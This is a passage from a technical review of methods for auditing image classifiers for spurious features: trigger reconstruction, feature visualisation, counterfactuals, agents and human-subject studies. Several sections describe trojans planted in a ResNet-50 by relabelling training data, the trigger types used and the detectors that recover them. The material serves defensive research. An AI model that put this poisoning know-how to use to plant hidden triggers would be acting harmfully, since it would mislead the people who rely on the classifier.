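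In the two-feature example, where the white-shark score is 2s + 3c, the picture with the highest score shows a complete shark in a complete cage. An auditor would see the cage, but it would look natural next to a shark. Real results are usually harder to interpret. *DEXTER* (Carnemolla, Pennisi et al., 2025) describes the pictures as often abstract, and gives this as part of the reason researchers turned to attribution maps. Unlike the earlier method, attribution maps need photographs.

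### Reconstructing a trigger

Neural Cleanse, a method from 2019, looks for a small patch that sends every clean picture to class k. It optimises a pattern Δ together with a mask m, which sets how much of the pattern shows at each pixel, from 0 (none) to 1 (only the pattern). The altered picture is

x′ = (1 − m) · x + m · Δ

and the search solves

minimise over m and Δ: average over clean pictures of [−log p_k(x′)] + λ · Σ_j m_j

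The first term is small when the model assigns all the altered pictures to class k, and the second keeps the patch small. The program repeats the search for every class and flags any class whose mask is much smaller than the others. The clean pictures can come from any class, such as coral reefs.

Favouring small patches suits trojans, because a small emoji can do what would otherwise take a large patch, but it suits cages less well. Suppose that, in the two-feature example, a complete shark covers 20% of the picture and a complete cage covers 60%. To raise the "white shark" score to match "coral reef", the patch needs either half a shark (10% of the picture) or a third of a cage (20%). The search would return half a shark, even though the cage has the larger weight, so the auditor would see nothing wrong.

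TABOR, also from 2019, adds further penalties on patch size. It recovered triggers of a few pixels but worked less well on larger and more complex ones.

To make an adversarial patch, a program pastes a patch of fixed size at random places on random pictures, distorts it randomly, and adjusts its pixels to raise the average probability of the target class. Another method, robust feature-level adversaries, produces the patch with a generator and adjusts the generator's internal numbers instead of the pixels, which tends to make the patch look like an object.

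Even a patch that looks like an object may work through a hidden pattern that a person can't see. Casper and colleagues therefore built a method that ends with real photographs, called SNAFUE:

1. Make ten synthetic patches with a generator.
2. Run them and 265,457 ordinary pictures through the classifier, and record the activations in the last layer before the class scores.
3. Take the 300 ordinary pictures whose activations most resemble those of a synthetic patch.
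4. Paste each one onto other photographs and keep the ten that raise the target class's probability most.

SNAFUE found faults that nobody had planted. Pasting in a cat made a classifier label envelopes as cartons, and pictures of parallel lines made it predict "spatula". In 19% of 5,000 pairs of easily confused classes, the best ordinary picture changed at least half of the predictions. Between unrelated classes (clothing and traffic), only one picture in 1,000 did.

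SNAFUE could miss the shark cage because step 3 discards every picture for which the classifier ranks the target class among its ten most likely answers. This step removes pictures of the target class, but it also removes pictures of an empty cage if the classifier already classifies them as a white shark.

### Twelve planted artefacts

To compare such methods, Casper and colleagues planted 12 trojans in a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. Four of these were the patches from their test of attribution methods.

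| Type | Triggers | How often the trigger worked |
|---|---|---|
| Patch pasted into the picture | Smiley emoji, clownfish, green star, strawberry | 92% to 98% |
| Style applied to the whole picture | Jaguar, elephant skin, jellybeans, wood grain | 82% to 100% |
| Natural feature already in the picture | Fork, apple, sandwich, donut | 31% to 43% |

The natural features are the most like a shark cage, because the researchers added nothing to the pictures and only changed labels. For example, they labelled photographs containing a fork as "cicada". For each of these trojans they relabelled about one training picture in 1,500, or roughly 850 pictures. An ImageNet class has about 1,300 pictures of its own, so pictures with forks made up a large share of the "cicada" class, far more than the 7% of apple pictures with a watermark. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that finding trojans may be much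 easier than finding real faults.

The study tested seven existing methods and two new ones, SNAFUE and a version of the generator method that retrains the whole generator to produce many different patches. For each method, 100 people looked at ten pictures per trojan and chose the trigger from eight options, so random guessing would be right 12.5% of the time. This is easier than a real audit, where nobody supplies a list containing the right answer.

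| Method | What it produces | Average result |
|---|---|---|
| TABOR | A patch with an optimised mask | Among the worst |
| Feature visualisation of the class, Fourier | A whole picture | Among the worst |
| Feature visualisation of inner neurons, Fourier | A whole picture for each neuron | Among the worst |
| Feature visualisation of inner neurons, CPPN | A whole picture for each neuron | In between |
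| Adversarial patch | A patch of optimised pixels | In between |
| Feature visualisation of the class, CPPN | A whole picture | Among the best |
| Robust feature-level adversaries | A patch from an adjusted generator | Among the best |
| The same with a retrained generator (new) | Many patches from one generator | Among the best |
| SNAFUE (new) | Real photographs to paste in | Among the best |

The best single method led people to the right trigger 49% of the time, well above guessing, without being given a picture of the trigger. People who saw the results of all nine methods together did best, but not by a statistically significant margin.

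No method succeeded on the style trojans, even though those triggers worked almost every time. Most methods produce a patch or an object, but a style has no location or outline. Casper and colleagues loosened TABOR's mask so that it could cover the whole picture, but this did not help. Many real artefacts are more like a style than an emoji, including the blurred backgrounds in Adebayo and colleagues' experiments and the hospital cues spread across the chest radiographs.

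### The 2024 competition

The network also contained four secret natural-feature trojans. A competition invited other researchers to identify them by any means and to beat the 49%. *The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* (Casper, Yun and colleagues, 2024) reports that Yun's team set a new record with RFLA-Gen2, an improved generator method. The table shows every team's guesses for the secret triggers, with the target class in brackets.

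| Entry | Spoon (lawn mower) | Carrot (drum) | Chair (coho salmon) | Potted plant (punching bag) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNAFUE | Spoon | Barrel | White dog | Boxing gloves |
| Prototype Generation | Spoon | Carrot | Chair | Christmas tree |
| FEUD | Spoon | Basket | Chair | Potted plant |
| TextCAVs | Spoon | Carrot | Chair | Potted plant |
| RFLA-Gen2 | Wooden spoon | Carrot | Chair | Flowerpot |

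These results are impressive because the triggers worked only 18% to 40% of the time. Some of the wrong answers are also informative. For example, boxing gloves often appear with punching bags, so the SNAFUE entry may have found a real spurious feature that nobody planted, although the competition could only count it as a mistake.

When Prototype Generation, a form of feature visualisation, maximised the class score, it tended to hide the trojans behind stronger features of the class. Changing the objective and rewarding varied pictures did not completely solve the problem. FEUD addresses it by penalising patches that resemble the target class. It then has one model describe the patch in words and a diffusion model redraw it more clearly. In the two-feature example, a penalty on shark shapes would leave the cage as the way to raise the score.

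TextCAVs works with words instead of pictures. The image-and-text model CLIP turns a word such as "carrot" into a list of numbers. A trained linear layer W converts that list into a direction v in the classifier's activations, and the method measures the slope of the class score in that direction:

v = W · CLIP("carrot"), sensitivity = v · ∂f_k/∂φ

If φ is the last layer before the class scores, the slope is just the weights w_k, so the calculation needs no images. It recovers roughly the 3 that the raw gradient gave the missing cage in the two-feature example, and it also names the feature, provided the word is on the list being tested. TextCAVs got its list by asking a language model for words related to each ImageNet class.

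Only TextCAVs and RFLA-Gen2 identified all four triggers, and both compared the suspect network with one that had no trojans. TextCAVs ranked words by how much more sensitive the suspect network was to them than the clean one. This comparison works when only one of the networks has been tampered with. The shark cage comes from the training data, so another classifier trained on ImageNet would probably also associate cages with white sharks. The comparison would then fail to reveal the association.

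Casper and colleagues conclude in their competition report that methods can now find patches and natural features, while style trojans "remain elusive". They suggest that either the methods are not good enough or people can't recognise these triggers when they see them.

### What the TrojAI programme found

Reese and colleagues, who rated trigger reconstruction highly in the TrojAI competitions, report acceptable results for it in more than half of the programme's rounds. In four rounds on image classification in 2020 and 2021, one team's reconstruction methods distinguished trojaned networks from clean ones with an AUC of 0.90 to 0.92. Another team scored only 0.61 to 0.71 in three of those rounds. These numbers measure detection, and a method can detect a trojan without producing a recognisable trigger.

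In a separate experiment on traffic-sign classifiers, the researchers optimised small patches on the signs and examined those that changed more than 80% of a trojaned network's answers. When the original sign belonged to a class with a planted trigger, 73% of the patches made the network assign it the same wrong class as the trigger did. Most of them also looked like the trigger. One patch, however, had the same effect as a photographic filter but looked nothing like one, so an auditor who trusted its appearance would have identified the wrong artefact.

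Reese and colleagues list several limits. Reconstruction assumes that the trigger is small and consistent, takes a lot of computing, and struggles when several triggers lead to the same class. Some of the programme's teams reduced these problems:

- K-Arm doesn't optimise a patch for every class in full. It repeatedly picks the class whose patch is small or shrinking fast, which cut scanning time by 62% to 99%.
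- FeatureRE constrains the network's activations as well as the pixels. It detected trojans with 93% accuracy in tests that included style triggers.
- UNICORN optimises a transformation of the picture together with the mask and pattern, so it can represent a filter. Its reconstructed triggers worked 95.6% of the time on average.

The last two results suggest that optimisation could recover style triggers. But neither shows that a person could recognise the style from the reconstruction, the test that every method failed in 2023.

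The detectors also flagged ordinary spurious features, called "natural" trojans, in clean networks. The TrojAI teams counted these as false alarms and built filters to remove them. One filter, Ex-Ray, compares the activations that a reconstructed trigger depends on with those that separate ordinary pictures of the two classes. If they overlap enough, it dismisses the trigger as natural. Cage bars help separate ImageNet's white-shark pictures from its coral-reef pictures, so Ex-Ray would probably dismiss the cage. Someone looking for spurious features should run these detectors without such filters and study the triggers that the filters would have dismissed.

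### Letting the search write a caption

DEXTER tries to avoid unreadable results by optimising words. It starts with a sentence that has blanks in it. A language model fills the blanks, a diffusion model draws the sentence, and the classifier scores the picture. For a class k the loss is

−log p_k(picture drawn from the sentence)

Every step is differentiable, so the program can backpropagate from the loss to a set of numbers that control word choice. Finally, another model looks for what the successful pictures have in common and writes a report on the classifier's likely biases.

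Carnemolla and colleagues call the method data-free because it uses neither training pictures nor labels. But its diffusion model has learned from a great many pictures, so it can hide or invent an artefact in the ways described for counterfactuals. When the target class is "white shark", the search may also settle on the word "shark", which would be accurate but useless. In a study, 100 people found that DEXTER's pictures matched the classifier's important regions better in meaning and context, while pictures from an earlier method without readable words matched them better in shape, texture and colour. An artefact such as a blur or a faint watermark is more likely to be a matter of shape, texture or colour.

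### Agents that propose and test

All these methods follow the classifier's gradients, so they can find a feature that nobody thought of, but their output may be impossible to interpret. An agent built on a language model states its hypotheses in words, but it tests only the hypotheses it generates, so it may miss such a feature.

*Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (Li, Lopez Camuñas and colleagues, 2025) describes SAIA, an agent that looks for the visual attributes a classifier depends on. Given a classifier and a class such as "vase", SAIA lists attributes that might matter, writes code to generate or edit pictures that vary them, and revises the list based on the classifier's scores. When it reaches a conclusion, a separate language model writes ten descriptions of pictures that should score high if the conclusion is right and ten of pictures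 that should score low. If the classifier's scores for the two groups are too close, the agent reconsiders and starts another round. Most runs ended after two to four rounds, and a full run of ten rounds cost about $3.

SAIA was tested on 130 recognition models built with 18 kinds of known dependence, such as on an object's colour, its setting, or the age or gender of the person using it. Each model combined an object detector with a second model that checked for the attribute, and lowered the score when the attribute was missing. The main measure was how often SAIA's conclusion correctly predicted whether a new picture would score high or low. This accuracy improved over successive rounds and was higher than for three simpler systems, including ten independent runs of an agent that did not check its own conclusions.

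SAIA's advantage was smaller on a second measure, in which a language model compared its description and a rival's with the true dependence. When the dependence was strong, the language model chose SAIA's description 59% to 62% of the time, where 50% would mean no advantage.

SAIA did less well when a dependence went against expectations, such as an apron detector's preference for aprons worn by men. Li and colleagues suggest that the language model's assumptions limit the agent's guesses. The agent used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from 2024, so an agent built on a current model might guess better. But a metal token in the corner of a radiograph is not an obvious thing to try, unlike a cage with sharks.

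Some of the models depended on two attributes. SAIA identified both in four out of five cases where the model needed both, for example a wooden bench on a beach, but in only one out of five where either was enough. The researchers think the agent tends to stop after finding one attribute, but it found neither in three of these five cases. This is worrying for classifiers like the one for pneumonia, which had many redundant cues to the hospital.

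The benchmark also differs from the shark problem because its models give a low score to any picture without the object, so an attribute alone can never produce the answer. SAIA's final check likewise compares pictures of the object with and without the attribute. For white sharks, it would compare caged sharks with uncaged ones, but a picture of a cage with no shark would be more informative. An agent could generate that picture, but the benchmark doesn't reward doing so.

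SAIA also used examples. One of its tools retrieves the 15 ImageNet pictures with the highest scores for the class, which for "white shark" might be photographs of white sharks, some of them in front of bars. Li and colleagues don't report how well the agent does without this tool. An auditor who lacks white-shark pictures could still run the tool on pictures of other classes, and those with the highest white-shark scores might well include cages. That search doesn't require a language model, but it does require a collection in which the artefact appears.

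SAIA coped fairly well with a faulty image generator. When the researchers replaced half of its requests with blank ones, it detected the problem and adjusted in 80% of cases. They also tested it on a tie detector biased towards men, with the generator set to draw either men or women more often. SAIA found the detector's bias every time, but took longer when the generator also drew more men. A generator that puts a shark behind every set of bars could slow an auditor in the same way.

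In two existing models, SAIA found dependences that the researchers believe nobody had reported. YOLOv8, which locates objects in street scenes, appeared to use crosswalks to recognise pedestrians. On real photographs, its average score was 0.49 with a crosswalk and 0.07 without one. CLIP appeared to use classrooms to recognise teachers, but the difference in score was only 0.02 on real pictures, compared with 0.05 on generated ones. CLIP's scores vary over a narrow range, so 0.02 may still matter, but the generated pictures clearly exaggerated the effect.

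*Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail* (May 2026) describes a method that does not depend on anyone's guesses. It splits a trained model's activations into separate directions, ideally one per concept, and uses gradients to pick out those likely to be spurious. In two standard tests, one on birds and backgrounds and the other on faces, suppressing these directions substantially improved accuracy for the groups the model had classified least accurately. The method needs no labels for the spurious feature, but it does need images to produce the activations, and someone still has to work out what each direction represents.

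## Do people recognise the artefact when they see the explanation?

Most of the methods described so far produce a picture, and somebody has to work out from it what the classifier relies on. An accurate attribution map doesn't help an auditor who sees the highlighted bars but doesn't realise they matter. Someone looking at a grid drawn over a reef will only learn about the cage if they recognise the grid as one.

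### Rating faulty classifiers

In their 2020 study, Adebayo and colleagues showed attribution maps to 54 people, most of whom had some experience with machine learning. The participants acted as quality testers at a company that sells dog-breed classifiers. For each classifier, they saw photographs, the predicted breeds and the maps, then rated whether it was ready to sell on a scale from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely").

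The faulty classifier had learned from photographs in which every breed had its own background, such as snow for the Great Pyrenees and a highway for pugs. The photographs that participants saw had these backgrounds too, so the artefact was always there to notice. These are the average ratings:

| Map | Sound classifier | Faulty classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Input gradient | 3.88 | 2.35 |
| SmoothGrad | 3.77 | 1.98 |
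| Integrated Gradients | 2.81 | 3.05 |

Adebayo and colleagues emphasise that participants did not convincingly reject the faulty classifier and that some still recommended it. But with gradient and SmoothGrad maps, participants rated the faulty classifier more than 1.5 points below the sound one, a large gap on a five-point scale. For all three kinds of map, most participants said that the faulty classifier's maps did not highlight the part of the picture they expected. With Integrated Gradients, they still rated the faulty classifier slightly higher than the sound one. No group saw the photographs without maps, so some people may have noticed from the photographs alone that every pug was standing on a road.

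Participants rejected classifiers with other faults more firmly. A classifier trained on random labels got median ratings of 1 or 2, but mainly because it predicted the wrong breeds. A spurious feature often doesn't provide that clue. For example, a classifier that recognises white sharks by the cage still labels caged white sharks correctly.

The 2022 study by Adebayo and colleagues had 200 participants, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model. It added a control condition in which people saw only the classifier's predictions. The researchers also warned only some participants, chosen at random, about possible artefacts.

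Besides SmoothGrad, they tested influence functions, which rank the training pictures by their effect on a prediction, and TCAV, which measures how sensitive a class score is to a named concept. TCAV resembles TextCAVs but learns each concept from example pictures instead of a word. Participants again rated dog-breed classifiers from 1 to 5, this time on their suitability for deployment. The table gives the median ratings.

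| Explanation | Sound, not warned | Sound, warned | Faulty, not warned | Faulty, warned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influence functions | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

The researchers conclude that no method was effective for people who had not been warned, and that only TCAV led people who had been warned to reject the faulty classifier. That is fair if "effective" means that people reject the classifier. However, people who saw SmoothGrad maps without a warning rated the faulty classifier 3 and the sound one 4, while people without explanations rated both 4. The maps seem to have made some people more doubtful of the faulty classifier, but not enough to reject it.

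The warning did not help people who saw no explanations. They gave the faulty classifier a 4 and the sound one a 3. TCAV probably benefited most from the warning because it gives a separate score for each named concept, so someone who has heard about a tag can look up the score for "tag". But someone must first think of the concept and collect pictures of it.

The paper doesn't state whether the pictures shown to participants contained the artefact, so it is hard to say how this applies to an auditor without examples of the affected class. If they did, the weak result for SmoothGrad is stronger evidence against attribution maps than if they didn't.

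A deployment rating is also an indirect measure of whether someone has found a fault. A person can give a low rating without knowing what is wrong, or find the artefact and recommend the classifier anyway. In pilot studies for *Do Users Benefit from Interpretable Vision?* (Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues, 2022), participants judged a model fit for deployment even when they knew it was biased.

### Choosing which features matter

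Sixt and colleagues therefore asked people directly which features a classifier used. They made artificial pictures of two invented animals, "Peeky" and "Stretchy", which are each built from eight blocks and differ in the position of their legs. In the training pictures, the animal's colour and the shape of its blocks were also correlated with the class, but its posture and the background were not.

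Their classifier was an invertible network, meaning that its activations can be turned back into a picture exactly. It computes activations z = φ(x) for a picture x and then a score, w · z + b, which is positive for one animal and negative for the other. To make a counterfactual, the researchers moved the activations in the direction of the weights and ran the network backwards:

x′ = φ⁻¹(z + α · w)

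This changes the score by α times the squared length of w. The method needs no separate generator, which could hide features or add its own.

In the main study, each of 240 people saw one of three explanations. One group saw rows of counterfactuals. Another saw "concepts" that a program had found in the activations, illustrated by pictures with the relevant regions highlighted. The third saw a simple grid of 50 pictures, sorted by the classifier's score. Participants then marked each of five features as relevant or irrelevant and earned a bonus for each right answer. The table covers 192 people, because the researchers excluded those who had misunderstood the task or copied and pasted their answers.

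| Feature | Right answer | Counterfactuals | Sorted grid | Concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leg position | Relevant | 100% | 86% | 46% |
| Animal colour | Relevant | 82% | 59% | 32% |
| Block shape | Relevant | 90% | 93% | 32% |
| Background | Irrelevant | 79% | 96% | 19% |
| Posture | Irrelevant | 71% | 70% | 32% |
| All five | | 84.5% | 80.8% | 32.2% |

Overall, the difference between counterfactuals and the grid was not statistically significant (p = 0.44). Counterfactuals helped people find the colour bias, which was hard to see in the grid. But they also led more people to think the classifier used the background, which it did not do in any consistent way. The researchers measured the counterfactuals with a second network and found that the background changed slightly, by 0.045, compared with 0.66 for leg position. Of the 21 participants who mentioned this background change, 12 took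 it as a sign that the background mattered.

The concepts scored below the 50% expected from guessing. Colour, shape and legs all occupy the same part of the picture, so highlighting the animal can't show which of them matters. One participant complained that every picture had at least the whole animal highlighted. Attribution maps would presumably have the same problem, although Sixt and colleagues did not test them. A shark cage is easier to single out because the bars and the shark are mostly in different places, but a colour cast or a blur would be just as hard.

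Some participants expected a relevant feature to appear in every picture of a class. They reasoned that colour couldn't matter because both animals were sometimes blue, and most of them missed the colour bias. An auditor with the same expectation would dismiss the watermark on the apples, since 93% of the training pictures didn't have one.

The sorted grid did well in this study, but it needs pictures of both classes, with the biases visible in them. An auditor who has only pictures of coral reefs would probably learn little from sorting them by white-shark score. The tie between the grid and the counterfactuals is therefore weak evidence about which would work better without pictures of the affected class. The task was also easier than an audit because participants chose from a list of five features instead of thinking of their own.

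### Dermatologists reading counterfactuals

In *Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration*, DeGrave, Cai and colleagues (2023) asked two dermatologists to compare images without giving them a particular artefact to look for. The study examined five classifiers of skin lesions, including two smartphone apps. A generator was trained to make two altered versions of each photograph, one that the classifier classified as benign and one that it classified as malignant. The dermatologists viewed the pairs independently, in random order and without knowing which version was which. They said which image looked more like a melanoma and recorded every attribute that differed. The full analysis covered thousands of images.

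Many of the differences were medically sensible. The most common was darker pigmentation in the lesion, which usually made classifiers more likely to predict melanoma. But the dermatologists also found that classifiers responded to hair, the texture of the surrounding skin and how pink the whole picture was. For one classifier, they noted a difference in pinkness in up to 42% of the pairs.

The researchers confirmed the finding about pinkness by changing the colour of 20,260 photographs without the generator. Making the photographs pinker shifted the predictions of one classifier, DeepDerm, towards benign and those of another, Scanoma, towards malignant, as the counterfactuals had suggested. They couldn't test most of the other attributes this way because no reliable technique existed for changing each one alone.

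This is the best evidence that people can identify unsuspected artefacts from counterfactuals. It involved real classifiers, and the readers' finding about colour held up in a separate experiment. The procedure also reduced the risk of attributing the generator's flaws to the classifier, because the readers compared two generated pictures instead of comparing one with the original. A flaw that the generator adds to every picture would appear in both.

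The study can't show how many features the dermatologists missed, because nobody knows all the features these classifiers use. Counterfactuals with visible flaws were also removed before the analysis. That makes sense for skin photographs, but someone screening altered reef pictures might mistake the grid of bars for a flaw and discard the pictures that show it.

Expert intuition was less useful for judging whole classifiers. Scanoma agreed most with the dermatologists about which image looked malignant, but other classifiers were more accurate, and Scanoma was among those affected by pinkness. If the dermatologists had rated how sensible each classifier seemed, they might have preferred Scanoma.

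The study had no group that used attribution maps. DeGrave and colleagues suspect that such maps would have missed most of the attributes, because many overlap or extend across the whole picture. This is plausible and fits the poor results Sixt and colleagues found for highlighted regions, but it is still a guess.

### Trust, satisfaction and prediction

Many studies of explanations don't test whether people can find a fault. In *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026), 65 graduate students with computer vision experience looked at gradient maps from classifiers trained in three ways. They rated whether each map gave enough information to understand the decision and whether it made them trust the classification. These ratings can show that people prefer one kind of map, but not that it helps anyone notice a spurious feature, and trust is the wrong response if the classifier is faulty.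 The user study by Carnemolla and colleagues didn't measure whether people could find a bias either.

Another common test is forward prediction, in which people study explanations and then predict the classifier's answers for new pictures. This is closer to finding a fault, because someone who has learned that bars lead to the label "white shark" should correctly predict that label for an empty cage. But the test only captures this if it includes pictures such as empty cages, because on ordinary photographs a person who thinks the classifier recognises sharks by their shape will usually predict the right answer too. Sixt and colleagues report that the 2020 user study of GANterfactual, a method that makes counterfactuals with a GAN, used forward prediction.

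*Sparks of Explainability* (2025) describes a forward-prediction experiment, in which people predicted a classifier's decisions. One group studied explanations, another had none, and a third, as a control, saw maps of whatever naturally catches the eye, computed without the classifier. This third group predicted the decisions worse than the group with no explanation. In the cat and dog experiment, attribution maps often marked a conspicuous watermark whether or not the network relied on it, so such maps may also actively mislead readers.

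None of the studies described here directly compared attribution maps with counterfactuals for finding an unknown artefact. The claim that counterfactuals are better at this therefore rests on what each method can display and on separate studies that used different images, participants and questions.

### Letting a model read the pictures

Looking through thousands of counterfactuals is slow, and several recent methods give the job to a vision-language model, which takes both images and text. Zablocki, Gerard and colleagues (2024), in *GIFT*, divide the work into four steps:

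1. Make counterfactuals for many pictures.
2. Have a vision-language model describe what changed in each.
3. Give the descriptions, with the classifier's answers before and after, to a language model that looks for patterns.
4. Test the proposed patterns by editing other pictures.

Combining many counterfactuals can settle questions that a single one can't. In the paper's example, a red metal ball turns brown and the classifier's answer changes. The classifier might be responding to red objects, red metal objects or brown ones, and other pairs of original and altered images can show which. For the white shark, a grid on one reef might be a quirk of that photograph, but grids on reefs, beaches and boats would suggest a general fault.

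The language model here summarises changes that the classifier's own counterfactuals produced, so it should be less limited by its expectations than SAIA, the agent that proposes features and then tests them. However, SAIA can correct a mistaken first interpretation. It once concluded that a teddy-bear detector responded to educational settings, but when it tested this on new pictures, it found that the high-scoring ones showed a child playing with the bear.

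A model that describes pictures can overlook a small change to something familiar. *Vision Language Models are Biased* (2025) tested five models on pictures of familiar things with one detail altered, such as a puma with five legs. When asked whether the animal had four legs, the models were right about every original picture but only 25% of the altered ones, below the 50% expected from guessing. Their answers apparently came from prior knowledge of the animals rather than from the pictures. These models date from May 2025 or earlier, so current ones may do better. But a model with this bias might describe a reef with faint bars as a coral reef, and the later steps of GIFT would then have no information about the bars.

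*UNBOX* (2026) relies less on a description of the finished image. Like DEXTER, it searches for words whose generated images get a high probability, but it uses only the classifier's output. For the class "daisy", the results suggested that a classifier was responding to the vegetation in the background. The method needs no training images, so it suits an auditor who has no examples of the affected class. Someone still has to inspect the words, the generated images and their Grad-CAM maps, and decide that vegetation is not a legitimate feature of a daisy.

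### Readers who have never seen the affected class

No study described here deliberately withheld the affected class from its participants. People in the 2020 study by Adebayo and colleagues saw dogs on the backgrounds that the classifier had learned. Participants in the study by Sixt and colleagues saw both animals. The dermatologists worked with benign and malignant lesions, which they also knew well from practice.

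A person who has seen many photographs of caged white sharks will find it easier to recognise a faint grid as a cage, but may think bars are a normal part of such a picture and not report them. Someone with only a reef photograph might find the bars strange.

A direct test would show participants photographs of reefs and other scenes, none containing a white shark, along with a classifier's white-shark score for each. One group would also see gradient maps for the white-shark class, a second would also see counterfactuals, and a third would see only the photographs and scores. All participants would describe in their own words what the classifier relies on. Some of the classifiers would not rely on a spurious feature, so the test could also detect false alarms. The closest existing evidence comes from the trojan experiments, in which people had to pick the right trigger from a list.

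## How is a suspected artefact confirmed?

An auditor who sees a grid drawn over a reef, or a bright patch on a heatmap, can guess what the classifier relies on. The auditor can test the guess by adding the artefact to pictures that lack it, or removing it from pictures that have it, and comparing the classifier's outputs before and after the change.

Adding a suspected artefact and removing it can lead to different conclusions. In the two-feature example, the white-shark score is 2s + 3c and the coral-reef score is 1. Adding a complete cage to the reef raises the probability of "white shark" from 27% to 88%, which changes the answer. Removing the cage from a photograph of a caged shark lowers the probability from 98% to 73%, and the answer stays "white shark". An auditor who only removed cages and counted changed answers would miss the fault. Adding a cage is also possible without white-shark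 photographs, because it requires only pictures of a reef and a cage.

### Pasting a watermark onto the test pictures

Boreiko and colleagues ran this kind of test on watermarks, which they suspected because their "granny smith" counterfactuals contained text-like shapes. They added a simulated iStockphoto watermark to the ImageNet test pictures. In one example, the robust classifier gave a picture of a bell pepper a 95% probability of being a bell pepper without the watermark. With the watermark, it classified the same picture as "granny smith" with 65% probability.

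The table shows results for three classifiers before and after adding the watermark. Precision is the share of "granny smith" predictions that are correct, and recall is the share of granny smith pictures that the classifier labels correctly. The percentages are consistent with a test set containing 30 granny smith pictures, and the counts in the last column are based on that number.

| Classifier | Accuracy, all classes | Precision | Recall | Wrong "granny smith" answers |
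|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust ResNet-50 | 57.5% → 50.4% | 61.1% → 43.8% | 73.3% → 70.0% | 14 → 27 |
| Ordinary ResNet-50 | 76.0% → 62.3% | 90.3% → 53.2% | 93.3% → 83.3% | 3 → 22 |
| EfficientNet-B7 | 86.6% → 84.1% | 90.3% → 68.3% | 93.3% → 93.3% | 3 → 13 |

Precision matters most here because it reflects the mistake the auditor expects. If a classifier treats the watermark as a sign of apples, it should start to label pictures of other things "granny smith". The ordinary ResNet-50 did this 22 times with the watermark and 3 times without it.

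The fall in overall accuracy would not have shown that the model linked the watermark to apples. A watermark can cause mistakes for many reasons, and Boreiko and colleagues point out that the lines in this one resemble features of bows, safety pins and reels. If each of the 1,000 classes had 30 test pictures, the ordinary ResNet-50 made about 4,100 more mistakes with the watermark, but it wrongly answered "granny smith" only 19 more times. Its accuracy would have fallen by almost as much without that link.

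Precision is not conclusive either, since any class can receive some of the extra mistakes. If 4,100 mistakes were spread evenly, each class would get about four, so 19 for one class is high but not astonishing. The EfficientNet gives clearer evidence. It made only about 750 more mistakes, less than one per class, yet it wrongly answered "granny smith" ten more times. Precision figures for other classes would have made the case stronger, as would a second test with unrelated text of the same size and contrast.

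Only the EfficientNet missed the same number of apples with and without the watermark, although the paper describes the number as unchanged. The ordinary ResNet-50 missed five of the 30 with the watermark and two without it. Presumably the watermark hurt recognition by covering part of the apple more than it helped as a cue.

The paper has no such test for the cage, so the only evidence about cages is the counterfactuals and the training pictures. A watermark is easy to add convincingly because real watermarks are also added to finished photographs. But a cage pasted over a reef would look odd, and the classifier might respond to the unnatural edges. Real photographs of empty cages would avoid this problem.

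### Pairs of pictures that differ only in the artefact

Some artefacts, such as a pacemaker in a chest X-ray, are harder to add or remove by hand. *Fast Diffusion-Based Counterfactuals for Shortcut Removal and Generation* (Weng, Pegios and colleagues, 2024) uses a diffusion model to do this. Its method, FastDiME, edits the image to change the output of a separate classifier trained to recognise pacemakers, whereas an ordinary counterfactual edits it to change the diagnosis.

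To protect the rest of the picture, the method repeatedly compares the edited version with the original, and restores every pixel that has changed only slightly:

x′ = M · x_edited + (1 − M) · x_original

The mask M is 1 where the two pictures differ by more than a threshold and 0 elsewhere. The researchers then give the original and the edited X-ray to the disease classifier and compare the probabilities it outputs. They don't need to know whether the patient has the disease.

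To test the method, they trained disease classifiers on data in which they controlled how strongly the artefact was linked to disease. At 100%, every diseased patient in the training data had the artefact and no healthy patient did. At 50%, the artefact was equally common in both groups, so it could not help predict disease. The table shows the average change in the predicted probability of disease.

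| Artefact and disease | Link in training | Fall after removing it | Rise after adding it | Average change, ignoring direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pacemaker, enlarged heart | 100% | 0.40 | 0.26 | 0.36 |
| Pacemaker, enlarged heart | 75% | 0.14 | 0.03 | 0.15 |
| Pacemaker, enlarged heart | 50% | −0.01 | 0.02 | 0.12 |
| Chest drain, collapsed lung | 100% | 0.04 | 0.22 | 0.13 |
| Chest drain, collapsed lung | 75% | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.07 |
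| Chest drain, collapsed lung | 50% | −0.01 | 0.02 | 0.03 |

The classifiers responded more when the link in training was stronger. The average absolute change showed the same pattern for ruler marks in photographs of skin lesions and for smiles in an age classifier.

Weng and colleagues rely mainly on the last column, but the columns that keep the direction of the change seem more useful. Pacemakers did not help predict the label in the 50% classifier's training data, yet its output still moved by an average of 0.12, not much less than the 0.15 for the 75% classifier. Editing disturbs a picture in small ways that can push the output up or down. Most of these disturbances cancel when the direction is kept, which makes the two classifiers easier to tell apart (−0.01 against 0.14). It also helps to test both adding and removing the feature. Removing the chest drain hardly affected even the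 classifier trained with a perfect link, while adding one raised its output by 0.22.

A simpler test would compare the classifier's performance on patients with and without pacemakers. Weng and colleagues explain that this can't establish the cause of a performance gap, because if X-rays with pacemakers also tend to contain text markers, either could be responsible. Comparing the classifier's output on two versions of one X-ray that differ only in the pacemaker can show whether the pacemaker itself has an effect.

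That depends on the generator changing nothing else, and it may alter the heart along with the pacemaker if the two usually go together in its training data. To reduce this risk, the researchers trained the pacemaker classifier only on patients who had the disease, which required pictures of the affected class. An auditor who has none could train a cage detector on pictures of aquariums and zoos, but would have to check that the edits added bars and not animals.

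### The same test for text

Text classifiers also learn spurious features. MNLI is a collection of sentence pairs, labelled by whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. The odds of a contradiction are 2.86 times as high when the word "never" appears, but a classifier trained on MNLI may or may not use this correlation.

Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, separate the two questions with an automatic procedure:

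1. A language model reads training examples without their labels and proposes surface patterns. It writes each pattern as a line of code that returns true or false for any text.
2. A statistical test keeps the patterns that are associated with a label in two separate parts of the data.
3. The program looks at texts that contain the pattern but have a different correct label, and keeps the pattern if the classifier wrongly predicts the associated label unusually often.
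4. A language model rewrites texts to remove the pattern without changing the correct answer. The code confirms that the pattern has gone, and a second language model checks the meaning.

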